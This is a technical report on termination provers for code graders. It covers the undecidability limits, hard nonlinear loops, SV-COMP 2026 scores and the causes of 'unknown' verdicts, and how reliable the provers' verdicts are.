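Although y changes on every pass, the condition x = 1 stays true and is enough to keep the loop going. Pulse∞ therefore ignores y and detects a repeat after one pass. Bounty would also compare the values of y and find no repeat until y wrapped around.

In the 2024 study, Pulse∞ analysed seven libraries totalling 1.3 million lines of code, taking less than three minutes for each. It found 11 previously unknown bugs, including four in the cryptography library OpenSSL. Pulse∞ is weaker at arithmetic than specialised provers. On 40 small nonterminating programs with nonlinear arithmetic, it found 15 infinite runs, while the tool DynamiTe found 19.

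*Non-Termination Proving* (Vanegue, Villard and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, covered more than 100 million lines of code, about half of them open source. Pulse∞ analysed the Linux kernel's 26 million lines in under 11 minutes. One of the bugs it found was in MP4Box, a multimedia tool. A loop over the points of a drawing advances its counter only for four known types of point, so the loop repeats forever when it reaches any other type.

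In the open-source code, Pulse∞ raised 287 alerts. The researchers classified 39 as bugs and 36 as loops meant to run forever, such as those waiting for events. They counted 203 false alarms, or about five for every bug.

The theory behind Pulse∞ rules out false alarms only if the tool has correct information about how library functions behave and which starting conditions are possible. Whether some of the findings count as bugs also depends on what a programmer expects from the rest of the system. For example, several projects contain loops that retry a failed memory request, and these run forever only if the request never succeeds.

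Pulse∞ had far fewer false alarms with a narrower check for infinite recursion, which looks for functions that end up calling themselves with the arguments and relevant memory unchanged. Meta ran this check for several weeks on proposed changes to a code base with hundreds of millions of lines in Hack, its variant of PHP. The check stopped tens of faulty functions from entering the code base, with "virtually no false positives". Most of the faults involved two or three functions that called one another in a cycle, which a reviewer reading one function at a time could easily miss.

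Pulse∞ is also fast enough to check each change separately. After an edit to one file in OpenSSL, it updated its analysis in six seconds, compared with 86 seconds for the first run. A grader could run it after each edit a model makes to an existing project, but getting no alert would not show that the new code terminates.

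## What undecidability rules out, and why nonlinear loops are hard

If a program stops on a given input, running it for long enough will confirm that. But for any sound termination prover, there are programs that stop on every input without the prover ever being able to prove it, however long it runs.

### A program that escapes the prover

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide the halting problem. A similar argument shows that no sound prover can prove termination for every program that always stops. Consider only programs that read one whole number and return another, and suppose that a sound prover could eventually prove termination for every such program that always stops. You could then run the prover on all these programs, a little at a time, and list each one for which it returns "terminates". The list P₁, P₂, P₃, … would contain all the programs that always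 stop.

Now write a program D that does the following with its input n:

1. Build the list until it contains Pₙ.
2. Run Pₙ on the input n.
3. Add 1 to the result and return it.

D always stops, because every program on the list does. So D must be on the list, say as P₅₀. But on input 50, D returns 1 more than P₅₀ does, which is impossible because P₅₀ is D. So no such prover exists.

A real prover's list is incomplete, and D is one of the missing programs. You could add D to the prover as a special case, but the same construction would then give another program missing from the improved prover's list. Infinitely many programs are missing, because if only finitely many were, you could add them all by hand and complete the list, which is impossible.

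"Runs forever" verdicts have the same limit. If a prover could eventually detect every program that never stops on a given input, a grader could decide the halting problem by running the prover and the program side by side until either the program stopped or the prover reported that it never would.

These arguments show that a grader will always need a rule for "unknown", because no future prover can eliminate that verdict. They don't give a program that every prover fails on. They also don't show how often a prover fails on ordinary code, since D is an odd program that contains an entire prover.

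### Programs with fixed memory

The argument assumes unlimited memory. With a fixed amount of memory, termination is decidable in principle. If the program reads no input while running, you can run it until it either stops or returns to an earlier state.

This rarely helps, because there are usually far too many states. A run that visited every combination of two 32-bit variables at a billion per second would take 585 years. For an array of 1,000 such integers, the number of combinations has more than 9,600 digits. Provers such as 2LS work much better than this by reasoning about many states at once, but they can still run out of time. Many programs also have no fixed limit on the number of states, because they request memory as they run or use Python's unbounded integers.

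### Which loops an algorithm can decide

For some restricted kinds of loops, an algorithm can always decide termination. This is where the border lies for mathematical integers:

| Kind of loop | Termination on all inputs |
|---|---|
| Linear updates, no branches | decidable |
| Linear inequalities in place of exact updates, no branches | open |
| Linear updates, two branches | undecidable |
| Polynomial conditions, no branches | undecidable |

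Ben-Amram and colleagues trace the positive result through three steps. Tiwari (2004) solved the problem for real variables, Braverman (2006) for rational ones, and Hosseini, Ouaknine and Worrell (2019) for integers. One of Braverman's examples shows how the method works. Both variables change at once:

```
while (4*x + y >= 1)  (x, y) = (-2*x + 4*y, 4*x);
```

If x starts at √17 − 1, or about 3.12, and y at 4, each pass multiplies both variables by about 3.12, and the loop never ends. No two rational numbers have exactly this ratio, so every rational start that enters the loop also has a component that each pass multiplies by about −5.12. This component grows faster and changes sign on every pass, so it eventually makes 4x + y negative, which ends the loop. From x = 3 and y = 4, which is close to the ratio that never ends, the loop stops after ten passes.

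The two factors, 3.12 and −5.12, are the eigenvalues of the update. The decision procedure computes them and determines which components dominate in the long run. For some starting values, the dominant components can almost cancel, and the outcome depends on the smaller ones. The procedure doesn't need to settle those cases, because if such a starting value might lead to an infinite run, some other starting value that is easier to analyse definitely does.

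#### One starting value can be harder than all of them

That shortcut doesn't work if the program fixes the starting values. In this example, a and b hold consecutive terms of a sequence:

```c
a = 1;  b = 1;
while (a != 0) { t = b - 2*a;  a = b;  b = t; }
```

The values of a are 1, 1, −1, −3, −1, 5, 7, −3, −17 and so on. They change sign irregularly, but they are all odd, so a is never 0 and the loop never ends. Each term depends on the previous two. The Skolem Problem is to find an algorithm that decides, for any sequence built in this way from earlier terms, whether it ever reaches 0.

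According to *Twisted Rational Zeros and Local-Global Principles for Linear Recurrence Sequences* (2026), such algorithms exist for sequences in which each term depends on up to four previous ones, but the problem is open from five onwards. Bacik (2025), in *Completing the picture for the Skolem Problem on order-4 linear recurrence sequences*, settled the last remaining case for four, where the terms can be complex numbers. Apart from some degenerate sequences, each sequence contains only finitely many zeros, but according to *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026), none of the known proofs of this shows how to find them. In that paper, Luca, Ouaknine and Worrell show that the problem is decidable if Cramér's conjecture about the gaps between prime numbers is true.

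According to *Positivity Proofs for Third-Order Holonomic Sequences via Differences Scaled by Rational Functions* (2026), the problem was still open in November 2026, after almost 90 years. A loop that continues while a ≥ 0 leads to a problem at least as hard. For integer loops with linear updates, no branches and fixed starting values, the known results cover up to four variables.

#### Division, branches and polynomials

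Integer division can take a loop out of the decidable class, even without an `if` statement. Ben-Amram and colleagues give this example:

```c
while (4*x >= y && y >= 1) x = (2*x + 1) / 5;
```

Because the division rounds down, the new x is a whole number between (2x − 3)/5 and (2x + 1)/5. The prover has to describe the update with these two inequalities instead of a single linear formula. This loop is easy because x falls on every pass, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide termination for all loops of this form. A polynomial-time algorithm does exist for loops where each inequality limits only a single variable or the sum or difference of two.

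With branches, a loop can act as an interpreter. Take a very simple machine with two counters and instructions that add 1, subtract 1 or test whether a counter is 0. Such a machine can carry out any computation, given suitable instructions. The loop below runs a short program for it, which moves the contents of a into b. The variable pc stores the number of the next instruction:

```c
while (pc < 4) {
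    if (pc == 1)      { if (a > 0) pc = 2; else pc = 4; }
    else if (pc == 2) { a = a - 1;  pc = 3; }
    else              { b = b + 1;  pc = 1; }
}
```

Any program for the machine translates into a loop like this, so an algorithm that could decide termination for all such loops would decide it for all programs. Ben-Amram and colleagues describe a more elaborate translation that needs only two branches. The undecidable class still contains many easy loops, including the branching examples that T2 and Ultimate Automizer can prove terminating.

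Polynomial conditions can make a loop hard even if its body is empty:

```c
while (x*x*x + y*y*y + z*z*z == 42) { }
```

Over the mathematical integers, this loop can run forever only if three cubes add up to 42. Mathematicians searched for decades before Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in 2019, using three 17-digit numbers. In 1970, Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a whole-number solution. So no algorithm can decide termination for all loops of this kind.

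For some polynomial loops, an algorithm can decide whether the loop stops if the starting values are fixed. Suppose the variables can be ordered so that each new value is a constant times the old one plus a polynomial in later variables, as in `x = x + y*y; y = y - 3`. The algorithm can then write a formula for the values after k passes and calculate a point after which the loop condition stays true or stays false. It only has to check the passes up to that point.

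A related problem involves a program that repeatedly multiplies a 2 × 2 integer matrix by one of several given matrices, choosing freely each time. *Mortality Is Undecidable for 2 × 2 Integer Matrices* (2026) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every set of given matrices, whether the program can ever reach the all-zero matrix. The researchers developed the proof with OpenAI Codex and Claude Code and formalised it in Lean.

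### An open problem in four lines

The Collatz loop shows how little code it takes to reach an unsolved problem:

```c
while (n > 1) {
    if (n % 2 == 1) n = 3*n + 1;
    else n = n / 2;
}
```

From n = 6, the values are 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. From n = 27, the loop makes 111 passes and n peaks at 9,232. The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops for every n. Terence Tao proved that almost all starting values eventually lead to numbers far below where they began, but a termination proof must cover every starting value.

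In a 2025 computation cited in *Up or down at every integer* (2026), David Barina checked all starting values up to 2^71. That covers every 64-bit integer, so a Python version of the loop stops for any such input. This doesn't prove that a C version stops, because its values can overflow. From n = 113,383, for example, they reach 2,482,111,348, which is too large for a signed 32-bit integer.

Emre Yolcu, Scott Aaronson and Marijn Heule tried to prove the Collatz conjecture with termination provers. They translated it into a set of rules for rewriting strings, which terminates exactly if the conjecture is true. Their prover proved some weaker versions but not the original. Stuart Kurtz and Janos Simon proved in 2007 that no algorithm can solve a general form of the problem, which allows more than two cases and other constants.

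In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean accepted. The disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in the part of Lean that checks proofs, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a bug report. The conjecture remains open, and new papers such as *Divergent Trajectories in the 3x+1 Problem and a S-Units Equation* (2026) were still appearing in November 2026.

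Code for ordinary tasks probably very rarely depends on an open problem. Most of its loops count, follow a list or use up input, and T2's quick preliminary step handled most of the loops in its benchmarks. But the Collatz loop is a popular programming exercise, so a collection of coding tasks could easily include it. No prover can currently prove that it terminates over the mathematical integers, so a grader that penalised "unknown" would penalise every correct solution to that exercise.

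More often, a loop stops because of a theorem that isn't built into the prover. For example, `while (!is_prime(n)) n = n + 1` finds the next prime. It always stops because there are infinitely many primes, as Euclid proved. Its ranking function is the distance to the next prime, which no linear or polynomial template can express.

### When variables multiply each other

Nonlinear loops are a more practical problem. In this one, x starts at 1 or more and y at 2 or more:

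```c
while (n > x) x = x * y;
```

With n = 100, x = 1 and y = 3, the values of n − x are 99, 97, 91, 73, 19 and −143. So n − x is a ranking function, and it is linear. Each pass lowers it by

x·y − x = x·(y − 1),

which is at least 1 because both factors are at least 1.

This last step is easy for a person, but Farkas' lemma can't produce it. The lemma only multiplies inequalities by fixed numbers and adds them up, whereas this proof multiplies one inequality by another. Treating `x * y` as an arbitrary value doesn't help, because the prover can then no longer use the fact that x grows. If y were a constant such as 3, the loop would be linear and this problem wouldn't arise.

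An SMT solver can work with the product directly, but Matiyasevich's result means that no solver has a complete method for integer multiplication. A common workaround, as with linear loops, is to let the variables be real numbers, for which complete methods exist. That works for x·(y − 1), but some facts hold only for integers:

```c
while (n >= 0) n = n + 4*x*(1 - x) - 1;
```

For any integer x, the product x·(1 − x) is 0 or negative, so n falls by at least 1. If x could be 1/2, n would never change.

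Overflow in machine integers is a different risk. Suppose the variables in the loop `while (n > x) x = x * y` are unsigned 32-bit integers, with n = 100,000, x = 1 and y = 65,536. The first pass sets x to 65,536. The second should set it to 2^32, but that wraps around to 0. x then stays at 0, so the loop never ends. The invariant x ≥ 1 holds for mathematical integers but not for the actual program, so a "terminates" verdict based on it would be wrong.

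### Finding the proof and checking it

Multiplication can cause trouble when the prover looks for a ranking function, when it looks for invariants and when it checks the finished proof.

The loop `for (i = 0; i < n*n; i++)`, which might visit every cell of an n × n grid, has the ranking function n² − i. No linear ranking function exists, because it would limit the number of passes to a multiple of n plus a constant, and the loop makes n² passes. The prover must therefore use a larger template. With five variables, a linear template has 6 unknown coefficients, a quadratic one has 21 and a cubic one has 56.

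In other loops, the ranking function is simple and the invariant is hard to find. Le, Antonopoulos and colleagues (2020), in *DynamiTe*, adapted this example from a program that computes square roots:

```c
s = 1;  t = 1;  c = 1;
while (t*t - 4*s + 2*t + 1 + c <= k) {
    t = t + 2;  s = s + t;  c = c + t;
}
```

The expression t² − 4s + 2t + 1 is 0 at the start and stays 0 on every pass, so the loop condition reduces to c ≤ k, and k − c is a ranking function. Without that quadratic invariant, the prover can't determine that the loop ends when c exceeds k.

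Even with the right function and invariants, checking can fail. Zhu and Kincaid (2024), in *Breaking the Mold*, state that for nonlinear integer loops, no algorithm can always decide whether a given function is a ranking function. To see why, take any polynomial p and this loop:

```
while (k >= 0 && p == 0)  k = k + 1;
```

If p is never 0, the loop never makes a pass, so k is trivially a ranking function. If p can be 0, the loop can make a pass that raises k, so k is not a ranking function. An algorithm that could always check k would therefore decide whether any polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

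### Methods for nonlinear loops

Le and colleagues built DynamiTe to find candidate ranking functions by running the program on random inputs. It stops each loop after a set number of passes, such as 500. From the runs that finished on their own, it takes pairs of earlier and later states and uses an SMT solver to find template coefficients that fit them. The candidate may be wrong for other inputs, so DynamiTe passes it to a safety checker, using the same kind of added code as Terminator. If the check fails, the counterexample can provide new runs for finding another candidate.

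For the loop with s, t and c, DynamiTe found k − c in under eight seconds, but Ultimate's safety checker took 167 seconds to prove it correct.

The researchers also created 38 nonlinear programs, all intended to terminate, from an SV-COMP collection of small mathematical routines, including square roots, integer division, greatest common divisors and sums of powers. DynamiTe proposed ranking functions for 34, but the safety checkers could confirm only eight. The researchers inspected the unconfirmed functions by hand and judged them correct. For these programs, checking ranking functions was a much bigger obstacle than proposing them. Ultimate Automizer could not handle any of the 38 programs at the time.

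DynamiTe also exposed a mistake in the test set. The researchers had accidentally left the statement `c++` out of one program, so its loop never ended and DynamiTe found no terminating runs.

Zhu and Kincaid don't use templates. They replace ordinary arithmetic with weaker rules that make the search decidable. Anything that follows from these rules also holds for ordinary integers, so the proofs remain valid. Within this weaker arithmetic, the method is guaranteed to find a polynomial ranking function, or a lexicographic list of them, if one exists, whatever its degree or length. But the rules omit some true facts about integers, so the method can miss proofs that depend on them.

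KoAT can also handle some polynomial loops by directly calculating the values after k passes. In more recent work, language models propose the ranking functions.

Proving that a nonlinear loop can run forever may be easier than proving that it terminates. Metta and colleagues tested Bounty and other tools on 19 nonterminating programs from the nonlinear termination category of SV-COMP 2024. Bounty found infinite runs in 15, while no other tool found more than five. Bounty needs only one set of values for which the multiplications return the loop to an earlier state, whereas a termination proof has to cover all possible values.

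### Nonlinear arithmetic in everyday code

Many common routines multiply or divide variables, but their termination often doesn't depend on the result:

| Code | Ranking function | Nonlinear fact the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest common divisor, replacing (a, b) with (b, a % b) | b | a % b is less than b |
| Modular exponentiation, halving the exponent e on each pass | e | none |
| String hash, `h = 31*h + c` for each character c | number of characters left | none |
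| Integer square root, `while ((a+1)*(a+1) <= n) a = a + 1` | n − a | (a + 1)² ≤ n implies a ≤ n |

For a = 48 and b = 18, the greatest-common-divisor loop gives b the values 18, 12, 6 and 0. A prover can describe the remainder r exactly with the equation a = q·b + r and the limits 0 ≤ r < b. The proof needs only the limits, so the prover can drop the equation, which contains a product. In modular exponentiation, it can replace the products with arbitrary values, since none of them affects e. The square-root loop is harder because the product is in the loop condition. Le and colleagues reported in 2020 that Ultimate, AProVE and another prover, SeaHorn, could not prove that it terminates.

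Hash tables can need real number theory. If the slot for a new entry is full, some tables try other slots at distances 1, 4, 9 and so on:

```c
i = 0;
while (used[(h + i*i) % 8]) i = i + 1;
```

Dividing a square by 8 always leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 4, so this loop examines only three of the eight slots. If those are full, it runs forever, even if the other five are free. With `i*(i+1)/2` in place of `i*i`, the search reaches all eight slots, so it stops whenever one is free. Proving this requires reasoning about the remainders these numbers leave when divided by 8, which a polynomial ranking function doesn't capture.

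Newton's method for square roots depends on rounding. The following loop approximates √2, starting from x = 1:

```c
while (fabs(x*x - 2) > 1e-16) x = (x + 2/x) / 2;
```

Over the real numbers, the loop stops after a few passes, but in double precision it never stops, because the computed value of `x*x` always differs from 2 by at least 4.4 × 10^−16. Raising the tolerance to 1e-15 makes it stop. An integer version that continues only while the estimate keeps falling avoids the problem, because the estimate is then a ranking function.

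## How often the provers answer, and why they say unknown

Every prover must sometimes return "unknown". SV-COMP 2026 tested termination provers on 2,146 C programs, of which 1,346 terminate and 800 can run forever. PROTON, which looks for repeated states, won with 3,368 of 3,734 possible points. Ultimate Automizer scored 2,616 and AProVE 2,077.

### From points to solved programs

These totals are not solve rates. Beyer and Strejček explain that the organisers divide a prover's points in each group of programs by the size of the group, add the results and multiply the sum by the average group size. The termination category has four groups, so AProVE's total is

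(8/34 + 400/281 + 286/201 + 1,287/1,630) × 536.5 ≈ 2,077.

Each group has equal weight, although the smallest has 34 programs and the largest has 1,630. In the smallest group, which contains programs with bit operations, AProVE got 8 points and Ultimate got 50. If AProVE had also got 50, its total would have been about 2,740, enough for second place.

The raw counts give a clearer picture:

| | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
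|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "terminates" (out of 1,346) | 1,268 | 963 | 970 |
| Correct "runs forever", confirmed (out of 800) | 512 | 595 | 41 |
| Correct "runs forever", not confirmed | 162 | 5 | 42 |
| Wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything else | 203 | 583 | 1,093 |

Beyer and Strejček combine the first two rows into one count of solved programs, but the scores make it possible to separate them. A correct "terminates" earns 2 points and a confirmed "runs forever" earns 1. Ultimate solved 1,558 programs and got 2,521 points before weighting, so 2,521 − 1,558 = 963 of its verdicts were correct "terminates" answers.

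Ultimate and AProVE each gave correct verdicts for 72% of the programs that terminate. PROTON reached 94%, although the competition only compared these verdicts with the known answers and did not require a checked proof. AProVE came third mainly because it rarely detected infinite runs, finding them in only 83 of the 800 programs even when its unconfirmed verdicts are counted.

The last row includes "unknown" verdicts, timeouts, crashes, exhausted memory, and "runs forever" verdicts whose witness (the file in which a prover records its argument) is missing or malformed. The report on the competition does not give separate totals for these. The status and log of every run are in a 29.5 GB archive by Beyer and Strejček (2026), *Results of the 15th Intl. Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP 2026)*.

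A grader would probably see a different mix of programs. In the benchmark set, 37% can run forever, a much higher share than one would expect in code from a capable model. Suppose the share were 2% and each prover kept its success rates for the two kinds of program. Counting unconfirmed verdicts, the share of programs with a correct verdict would change as follows:

| | Benchmark mix | 2% can run forever |
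|---|---|---|
| PROTON | 90% | 94% |
| Ultimate Automizer | 73% | 72% |
| AProVE | 49% | 71% |

AProVE looks much weaker than Ultimate in the competition, but on such a mix they would be almost level.

Unanswered programs can also take up most of the computing time. Ultimate used about 40 seconds of processor time per solved program, PROTON 45 and AProVE 110. Ultimate's solved programs took 17 hours in total. If its other 583 runs had all used the 15 minutes allowed, they would have taken another 146 hours. A grader with a shorter limit would save much of this time but lose some of the slower proofs.

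### Different provers for different programs

Scores in SV-COMP (2026) vary widely by group. The last two rows cover real-world software that the organisers count in a separate category, outside the 2,146 programs. AProVE did not enter that category.

| Kind of program | Programs | Maximum points | PROTON | Ultimate Automizer | AProVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit operations | 34 | 57 | 55 | 50 | 8 |
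| Control flow | 281 | 501 | 441 | 393 | 400 |
| Heap | 201 | 390 | 352 | 168 | 286 |
| Other | 1,630 | 2,544 | 2,184 | 1,910 | 1,287 |
| Linux drivers | 215 | 257 | 37 | 201 | – |
| uthash library | 32 | 64 | 54 | 0 | – |

AProVE did much better than Ultimate on the heap programs, which fits AProVE's method of replacing pointers and lists with integers. Ultimate was far ahead on bit operations. PROTON led in all four main groups but got less than a fifth of Ultimate's points on the Linux drivers, possibly because of unsupported features like those that limited its earlier search Bounty.

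The uthash result is the most worrying for a grader. All 32 of these hash-table programs terminate, but PROTON proved termination for 27 and Ultimate for none. A grader that relied on Ultimate alone would have no evidence about any of them, and if it treated "unknown" as a failure, it would reject 32 correct programs.

Running both provers would help. Only 42 of the driver programs terminate, so Ultimate earned at most 84 of its 201 points from them. At least 117 points must come from "runs forever" verdicts at one point each, so Ultimate solved at least 159 drivers. Together with PROTON's 27 uthash programs, that makes at least 186 of the 247 real-world programs.

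The provers also differ on individual programs. In an older comparison on AProVE's website, Ultimate found an infinite run in a program called `2Nested` in 9 seconds, while AProVE timed out. On a program based on the Ackermann function, Ultimate answered in 12 seconds, and AProVE stopped without an answer after 540. But on `Arrays02`, AProVE found an infinite run in 6 seconds, and Ultimate stopped without an answer after 11.

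A quick "unknown" from one prover is therefore weak evidence of how hard a program is for another. A grader could run several provers at once and stop when one returns a definite verdict. This uses more processor time per program, and the grader also needs a rule for conflicting verdicts.

### Where "unknown" comes from

A poster by Beyer and Strejček (2026), *15th Competition on Software Verification*, describes an unknown result as "Failure to compute verification result". Only some of the possible causes of such a failure are related to how hard it is to prove that the program stops.

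#### Unsupported features

A prover may reject a program before it looks for a proof. Moussaoui Remil and Urban (2026), in *ReFuncTion*, describe how this happened to their own prover at SV-COMP 2026. They give these results for 2,384 termination tasks:

| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Unsupported feature | 1,926 |
| Timeout | 206 |
| "Unknown" after analysis | 131 |
| Correct "terminates" | 111 |

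ReFuncTion does not support unsigned integers, bitwise operations, recursion, `goto` or `break`. The first of these two loops is therefore outside its reach, although both do the same thing:

```c
while (n > 1) { if (n == k) break;  n = n - 1; }

while (n > 1 && n != k) n = n - 1;
```

ReFuncTion is an extreme case, but the more established provers also lack support for some language features, such as floating-point numbers in AProVE. If a grader logs these rejections separately, its operators can see which features to translate or which other prover to add.

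AProVE can also return "unknown" because it cannot prove that a pointer is valid. According to AProVE's help page, several other termination tools do not require such a proof.

#### No suitable ranking function or invariant

Of the 131 programs that ReFuncTion analysed without reaching a verdict, 101 do terminate. Moussaoui Remil and Urban mostly blame how their prover generalises from a few passes of a loop to every pass.

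ReFuncTion works backwards from the end of the program and computes how many steps can remain from each state. The loop `while (x > 0) x = x - 1` ends immediately if x is 0 or less, takes one pass from x = 1, and takes two from x = 2. Going through the values one at a time would never finish, so the prover has to generalise to all positive x, a step called widening. If it generalises badly, it has no upper bound on the steps for some starting values and returns "unknown".

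An "unknown" result can still contain useful information. In an example from Moussaoui Remil and Urban, ReFuncTion finds a bound of one step if z < x, and of three steps if z ≥ x and z + c < x. It finds no bound for the remaining inputs. The competition gives no credit for such partial results, but a grader could compare the inputs they cover with those the task allows.

Sometimes the prover's templates contain no ranking function for the loop. For example, multiphase templates contain none for the earlier loop that doubles one variable and triples another. More time would not help a prover that tries only those templates.

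A prover can also answer "unknown" because it is missing an invariant. For example, a prover limited to linear invariants cannot complete the proof for the earlier square-root program with s, t and c, even if it tries the right ranking function.

#### Time and memory

Some runs time out. Of ReFuncTion's 206 timeouts, 200 came from a single family of programs, `eca-rers2012`, that all follow the same pattern. Those 200 timeouts reflect one weakness rather than general slowness. ReFuncTion took 2.7 seconds on average to reach a correct verdict, compared with 54 seconds to return "unknown".

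An SV-COMP (2018) results table for the tool PeSCo shows two different kinds of failure. On one program, PeSCo used up its 15 GB of memory after 340 seconds. On another, `Bangalore_v4`, it returned "unknown" after 4 seconds, using only 290 MB. Higher limits might have helped with the first program but not the second.

A prover can also set its own, stricter limits. *PROTON* (2024) describes a search for repeated states that stops after two minutes or 1,000 copies of the loop body, whichever comes first. Raising a grader's overall time limit from 15 minutes to an hour would not help this search unless the grader also changed these limits.

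Within a run, the SMT solver may also time out on a single formula, especially one with nonlinear arithmetic.

#### Crashes

Provers are large programs and have bugs themselves. *termCOMP '26* (Frohn, 2026) reports that the prover MuVal had 94 errors at the 2026 Termination Competition, a separate event from SV-COMP, after a last-minute update. AProVE won the C category there by only 12 points.

A single program can produce almost every kind of failure. An older table from SV-COMP lists 16 results for `Arrays02`, the program on which AProVE beat Ultimate:

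- Three runs correctly found that the program can run forever, each in less than nine seconds.
- Five runs timed out.
- Three runs returned "unknown" in less than a second.
- Four runs ended with an error, two of them immediately and two after more than 14 minutes.
- One entry was marked "disqualified".

If a grader recorded every unsuccessful run only as "unknown", a broken installation would look the same as a difficult proof. Immediate errors are especially important to check, because a missing file or a wrong option could cause the same error on every program.

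### From the benchmarks to AI-written code

The competition results are at best a rough guide to how often a prover would answer on AI-written code. One reason is that the developers know the test programs. Beyer and Strejček explain that participants can submit their tools repeatedly during a training phase, look at the results and fix bugs before the final runs. The organisers freeze the set of programs about two weeks before this phase ends. The training phase makes the tools more reliable, but it also means the final scores do not measure performance on unfamiliar code.

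How often a prover answers also depends on the choice of programs. Researchers wrote many of them to test provers, as the name of one collection, `termination-crafted`, suggests. Such programs often contain a difficult loop and little else. AI-written code may have easier loops surrounded by strings, data structures and library calls, which can stop a prover before it reaches the loop.

The Linux drivers and the uthash programs are closer to ordinary software. But 173 of the 215 driver programs can run forever, so this group mainly tests whether a prover can find infinite runs. The uthash group has only 32 programs, all built around the same library.

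Results from a collection of real bugs suggest that success rates can fall sharply outside the usual benchmarks. 2LS found infinite runs in 81% of the programs that Metta and colleagues tested, but in under 2% of the nonterminating programs that Fathi and colleagues ran with arbitrary inputs. The two experiments were set up differently, so the comparison is inexact.

Competition programs also come ready for analysis, whereas a language model often writes a single function. Someone then has to write a `main` function that supplies the inputs. For a function that counts the words in a string, it could look like this:

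```c
int main(void) {
    char s[16];
    __VERIFIER_nondet_memory(s, 15);
    s[15] = '\0';
    return count_words(s);
}
```

SV-COMP introduced `__VERIFIER_nondet_memory` in 2026 to fill a block of memory with arbitrary values. The organisers plan more tasks to test whether tools support it. With this `main` function, a proof covers every string of up to 15 characters, but not longer ones. A larger buffer would cover more inputs but might take longer to analyse.

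All of these rates are for C, which is a more serious limit. SV-COMP has started to collect Java programs from GitHub with a tool called ARG-V, but the competition gives no termination rates for Java, Python or JavaScript.

The large-scale runs of Pulse∞ covered ordinary open-source projects, but Pulse∞ never tries to prove termination, so these runs do not show how often a prover could pass correct code.

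The most direct way to find how often the provers give a definite verdict on a particular model's programs is to run them on a sample. This does not require known answers, because the aim is only to count the verdicts. With 400 randomly chosen programs and a rate of 70%, the margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points. The sample should come from the same kinds of tasks that the grader will use, and the provers should run with the same time limit and method of supplying inputs.

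## How far a verdict can be trusted

In the termination category of SV-COMP 2026, PROTON, Ultimate Automizer and AProVE together returned more than 4,500 definite verdicts, and only one was wrong. In that case, according to Beyer and Strejček, PROTON reported that a terminating program could run forever. The same error rate may not hold for new code, because the tools' developers knew the competition programs. A tool can also give the correct verdict without a valid reason for it.

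A definite verdict can be wrong because the tool has a bug, because its model of the programming language differs from the real language, or because its method doesn't prove the verdict. An independent check of the tool's argument will often expose a bug, but a checker that uses the same model will repeat any mistake in it. If the method doesn't produce a proof, there may be no argument to check.

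### Bugs and mismatched models

*PROTON* describes a typical bug. When searching for a repeated state, the 2024 version failed to track one pointer in one program, so it wrongly reported that the program could run forever. In a loop such as `while (p != NULL) p = p->next`, ignoring `p` would make every pass look like a repeat, even as the loop approached the end of the list.

In a model mismatch, the reasoning is correct but applies to a different program. Integer overflow is one source of such errors, and library functions are another:

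```c
while (1) { if (x < 0) abort();  x = x - 1; }
```

This program always stops, because `abort` ends it once x is negative. A prover that treats `abort` as an ordinary function that returns will find an infinite run.

Running a second prover can reveal an error without showing which tool made it. At the 2026 Termination Competition, the provers VeryMax and KoAT contradicted each other on an integer transition system, and Frohn reports that the conflict "could not be resolved". The provers took the transition system directly as input, so different models of C can't explain the conflict.

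### What PROTON's "terminates" verdict rests on

PROTON first searches for a repeated state. If it finds none, it spends up to two minutes on a termination check that the *PROTON* paper calls "high confidence, but unsound". The check comes from VeriFuzz, a tool known for fuzzing (running a program on many generated inputs).

Part of this check can produce a real proof. Metta, Yeduru and colleagues (2023), in *VeriFuzz 1.4*, explain how a bounded model checker, with k copies of each loop's body, checks whether any input could require another pass. If none can, every loop finishes within k passes, so the program terminates. Otherwise the tool raises k and tries again, up to a preset limit. Take these two loops:

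```c
for (i = 0; i < 10; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)  sum += a[i];
```

Ten copies are enough to prove that the first loop stops, whatever the array contains. If n can be any 32-bit number, the second loop may need billions of copies, so the search reaches its limit without a proof.

VeriFuzz then moves to a second phase. PROTON's developers call their version of the whole check "value-bounded", which suggests it considers only a limited range of values. Such a check can miss a rare infinite run. The earlier loop `for (unsigned x = 0; x <= n; x++)` runs forever only if n is the largest unsigned integer, so a search that stopped at n = 100 would miss it.

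According to the title of its competition paper, PROTON 2.1, from 2025, uses a fine-tuned language model to propose ranking functions. A proposed function is a guess until a sound checker confirms it.

A "terminates" verdict from PROTON is a proof if the copies of the loop body covered every possible pass or if a sound checker confirmed a ranking function. The verdict alone doesn't show whether either happened. A grader that needs proofs could run the bounded check itself and treat PROTON's other "terminates" verdicts as weaker evidence.

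None of PROTON's 1,268 "terminates" verdicts in the 2026 competition was wrong, but this is limited evidence that such verdicts are reliable. Only a program that can run forever can be wrongly judged to terminate. PROTON correctly identified 674 of the 800 such programs, which left at most 126 on which it could have made this mistake. Even if those 126 were a random sample, zero errors would be consistent with an error rate of about 2% on programs of this kind. Outside the competition, PROTON wrongly answered "terminates" for the unsigned countdown that Fathi and colleagues tested.

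### When a guess earns points

The competition's scoring penalises wrong verdicts heavily, but it can still reward a confident guess. Suppose a tool's verdict is correct with probability p. The average number of points it earns is

- for "terminates": 2p − 32(1 − p) = 34p − 32
- for "runs forever": p − 16(1 − p) = 17p − 16

A "terminates" or "does not terminate" verdict has a positive expected score when its probability of being correct is above 16/17, or about 94.1%. "Unknown" scores zero, so to maximize its expected score, a tool should give a verdict whenever that probability exceeds the threshold. At 95%, a "terminates" verdict earns 0.3 points on average.

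To score points for a correct "runs forever", the tool must also supply a witness that at least one validator confirms. A wrong "runs forever" loses 16 points even without one. In 2026 a correct "terminates" scored its 2 points without a confirmed witness. The organisers ran validators on termination witnesses only as a demonstration, and the results did not affect the score.

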